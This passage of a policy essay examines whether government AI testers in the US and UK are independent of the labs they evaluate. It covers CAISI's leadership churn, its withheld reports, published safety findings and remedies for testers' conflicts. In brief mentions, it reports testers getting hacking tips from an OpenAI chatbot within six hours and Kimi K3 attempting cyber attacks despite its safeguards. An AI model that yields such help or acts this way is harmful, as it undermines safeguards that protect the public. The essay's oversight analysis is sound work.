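Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by when government testers don't publish their findings.

### Collin Burns, Chris Fall and the missing reports

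In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer says its dislike of the company was part of the reason. But department officials told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that they had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still being hired. His ties probably did count against him, since the officials gave no other reason and the administration was fighting Anthropic over military use of Claude at the time.

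Burns seems to have lost his job because of his link to Anthropic, before he could test anything. Whoever runs CAISI now has good reason not to look friendly to Anthropic, and that could bias its findings against the company. Critics usually worry about the opposite problem, that a tester's link to Anthropic will help the company.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the Commerce Department had simply announced Fall as the next director. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the department in a letter why the White House had reportedly ousted both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

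The White House has also become more involved in CAISI's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start answering to two presidential advisers. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. NIST already describes the centre as both the industry's main point of contact in government and a tester of its products, and these roles can conflict. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, but it has urged policymakers to give more support to an agency that examines its own products.

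In June, newspapers reported that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. He noted that a new executive order had created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Under that process, the head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

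The halt wasn't complete. CAISI later released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and in July it and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The government may be hiding American models' weaknesses from attackers, sparing American companies embarrassment, or both. But secrecy would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so it would show deference to the industry rather than to a safety-focused lab.

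### What the testers have found about Anthropic

The British institute is a better test, because it has criticized several companies. According to The Star, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

| Developer | Unfavourable finding | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Major safety gaps in Claude | The Star |
| Anthropic | Several vulnerabilities in Mythos and Fable | Anthropic's system card |
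| OpenAI | Testers got hacking tips from its newest chatbot in about six hours | The Star |
| OpenAI | Several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's system card |
| Google | Major safety gaps in Gemini | The Star |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it attempting cyber attacks in tests | Joint report with CAISI |

These findings count against the idea that the institute protects Anthropic. Transformer notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards both list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British testers were evidently willing to report flaws to both companies. But each company decides what goes into its system card, so there may be other findings that neither published.

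The institute's report on Mythos is harder to classify, because finding that a model is very good at hacking is bad news for the public but also supported Anthropic's warning and advertised its technology. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Someone suspicious could see this as an exchange of favours. But the institute also reported the same danger in a competitor's product. It found that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could complete its 32-step network attack much faster than a skilled human.

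The published findings are still too vague to show that the institute treats the two companies equally. The Star reports how long the testers took to break OpenAI's safeguards but gives no time for Claude's. Claude's safeguards may have lasted longer, or the reporter may have asked only about OpenAI. The institute has relevant figures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of trends in its tests since 2023, found that protection varied substantially between developers and between types of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders would need those figures for each company and model to check whether the institute's public remarks were milder about some labs than its measurements justified.

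They would also need to know how much effort the testers had put into each model. In a hypothetical case, Claude and ChatGPT are equally safe, and testers find one serious flaw in either for every six hours of work. If they spend 12 hours on Claude and 30 on ChatGPT, they will find about two flaws in Claude and five in ChatGPT. The institute could publish both results honestly and still make Claude look much safer.

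A proper check would therefore require records that the institute doesn't routinely publish, including which models it asked to test, any refusals, the hours spent on each model and the results of every test, even those that found nothing. Drafts of its reports from before and after the lab commented would show whether criticism was removed. Much of this is sensitive, but a parliamentary committee or a reviewer with security clearance could examine it in private and publish a comparison of the labs.

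Open-weight models could help researchers find out whether testers go easier on labs whose permission they need. Anyone can download and run a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 without asking its developer for access. If depending on labs for access makes testers less critical, their reports on models like this should be blunter than their reports on Claude or ChatGPT. But American officials also have political reasons to publicise the faults of Chinese technology, which spoils the comparison. Open-weight models from a European company such as Mistral would make a fairer one.

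### Remedies for testers' conflicts

Selling shares is the cleanest remedy for a financial conflict, as Hogarth's case shows, but requiring it makes hiring harder. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that divestment rules, pay caps and slow hiring leave the American government unable to compete for AI specialists. An engineer whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares might refuse a job that required selling them. The government could let such people keep their shares if they do research that doesn't involve judging a lab, and require a sale only from those who test models or approve reports.

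Recusal suits someone with a conflict at one company. A former OpenAI employee could test Claude and leave ChatGPT to colleagues. The British institute is big enough to arrange this, but CAISI has less than a third as many staff and would soon run short of people for some tests. Recusal is also much less useful when a lab's former employee runs the institute, because junior testers know they are criticising their boss's former company.

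Cooling-off periods address the risk that testers will favour a lab because they hope to work there. In a study of credit analysts, Kempf suggested barring them only from joining companies they had recently rated, so that they could still be rewarded for good work. Such a narrow ban is difficult in AI, where one tester may examine every leading lab's models within a year. A ban covering all those labs might deter people who want to work in government only briefly. Paying testers while they wait would help. If ten testers a year left for labs and each received six months' pay at the maximum salary of £145,000, the British institute would spend £725,000, or about 1% of its annual budget.

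An institute that is afraid of losing access needs a legal right to test, which none of these measures would give it. A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would require the leading developers to have a licensed auditor and would have CAISI oversee the licences, but it wouldn't make companies follow the auditors' recommendations. The bill has little chance of passing in this Congress. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have the same reason to please their customers as credit rating agencies do. A law that gave government testers direct access would avoid this, provided it also covered the information about training that they don't get now.

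Testers with a right of access could also commit, before each test, to publishing the result once the company has had a fixed number of weeks to repair any flaws. They would leave out details an attacker could use. Under a voluntary system, a lab that disliked its result could refuse to submit its next model.
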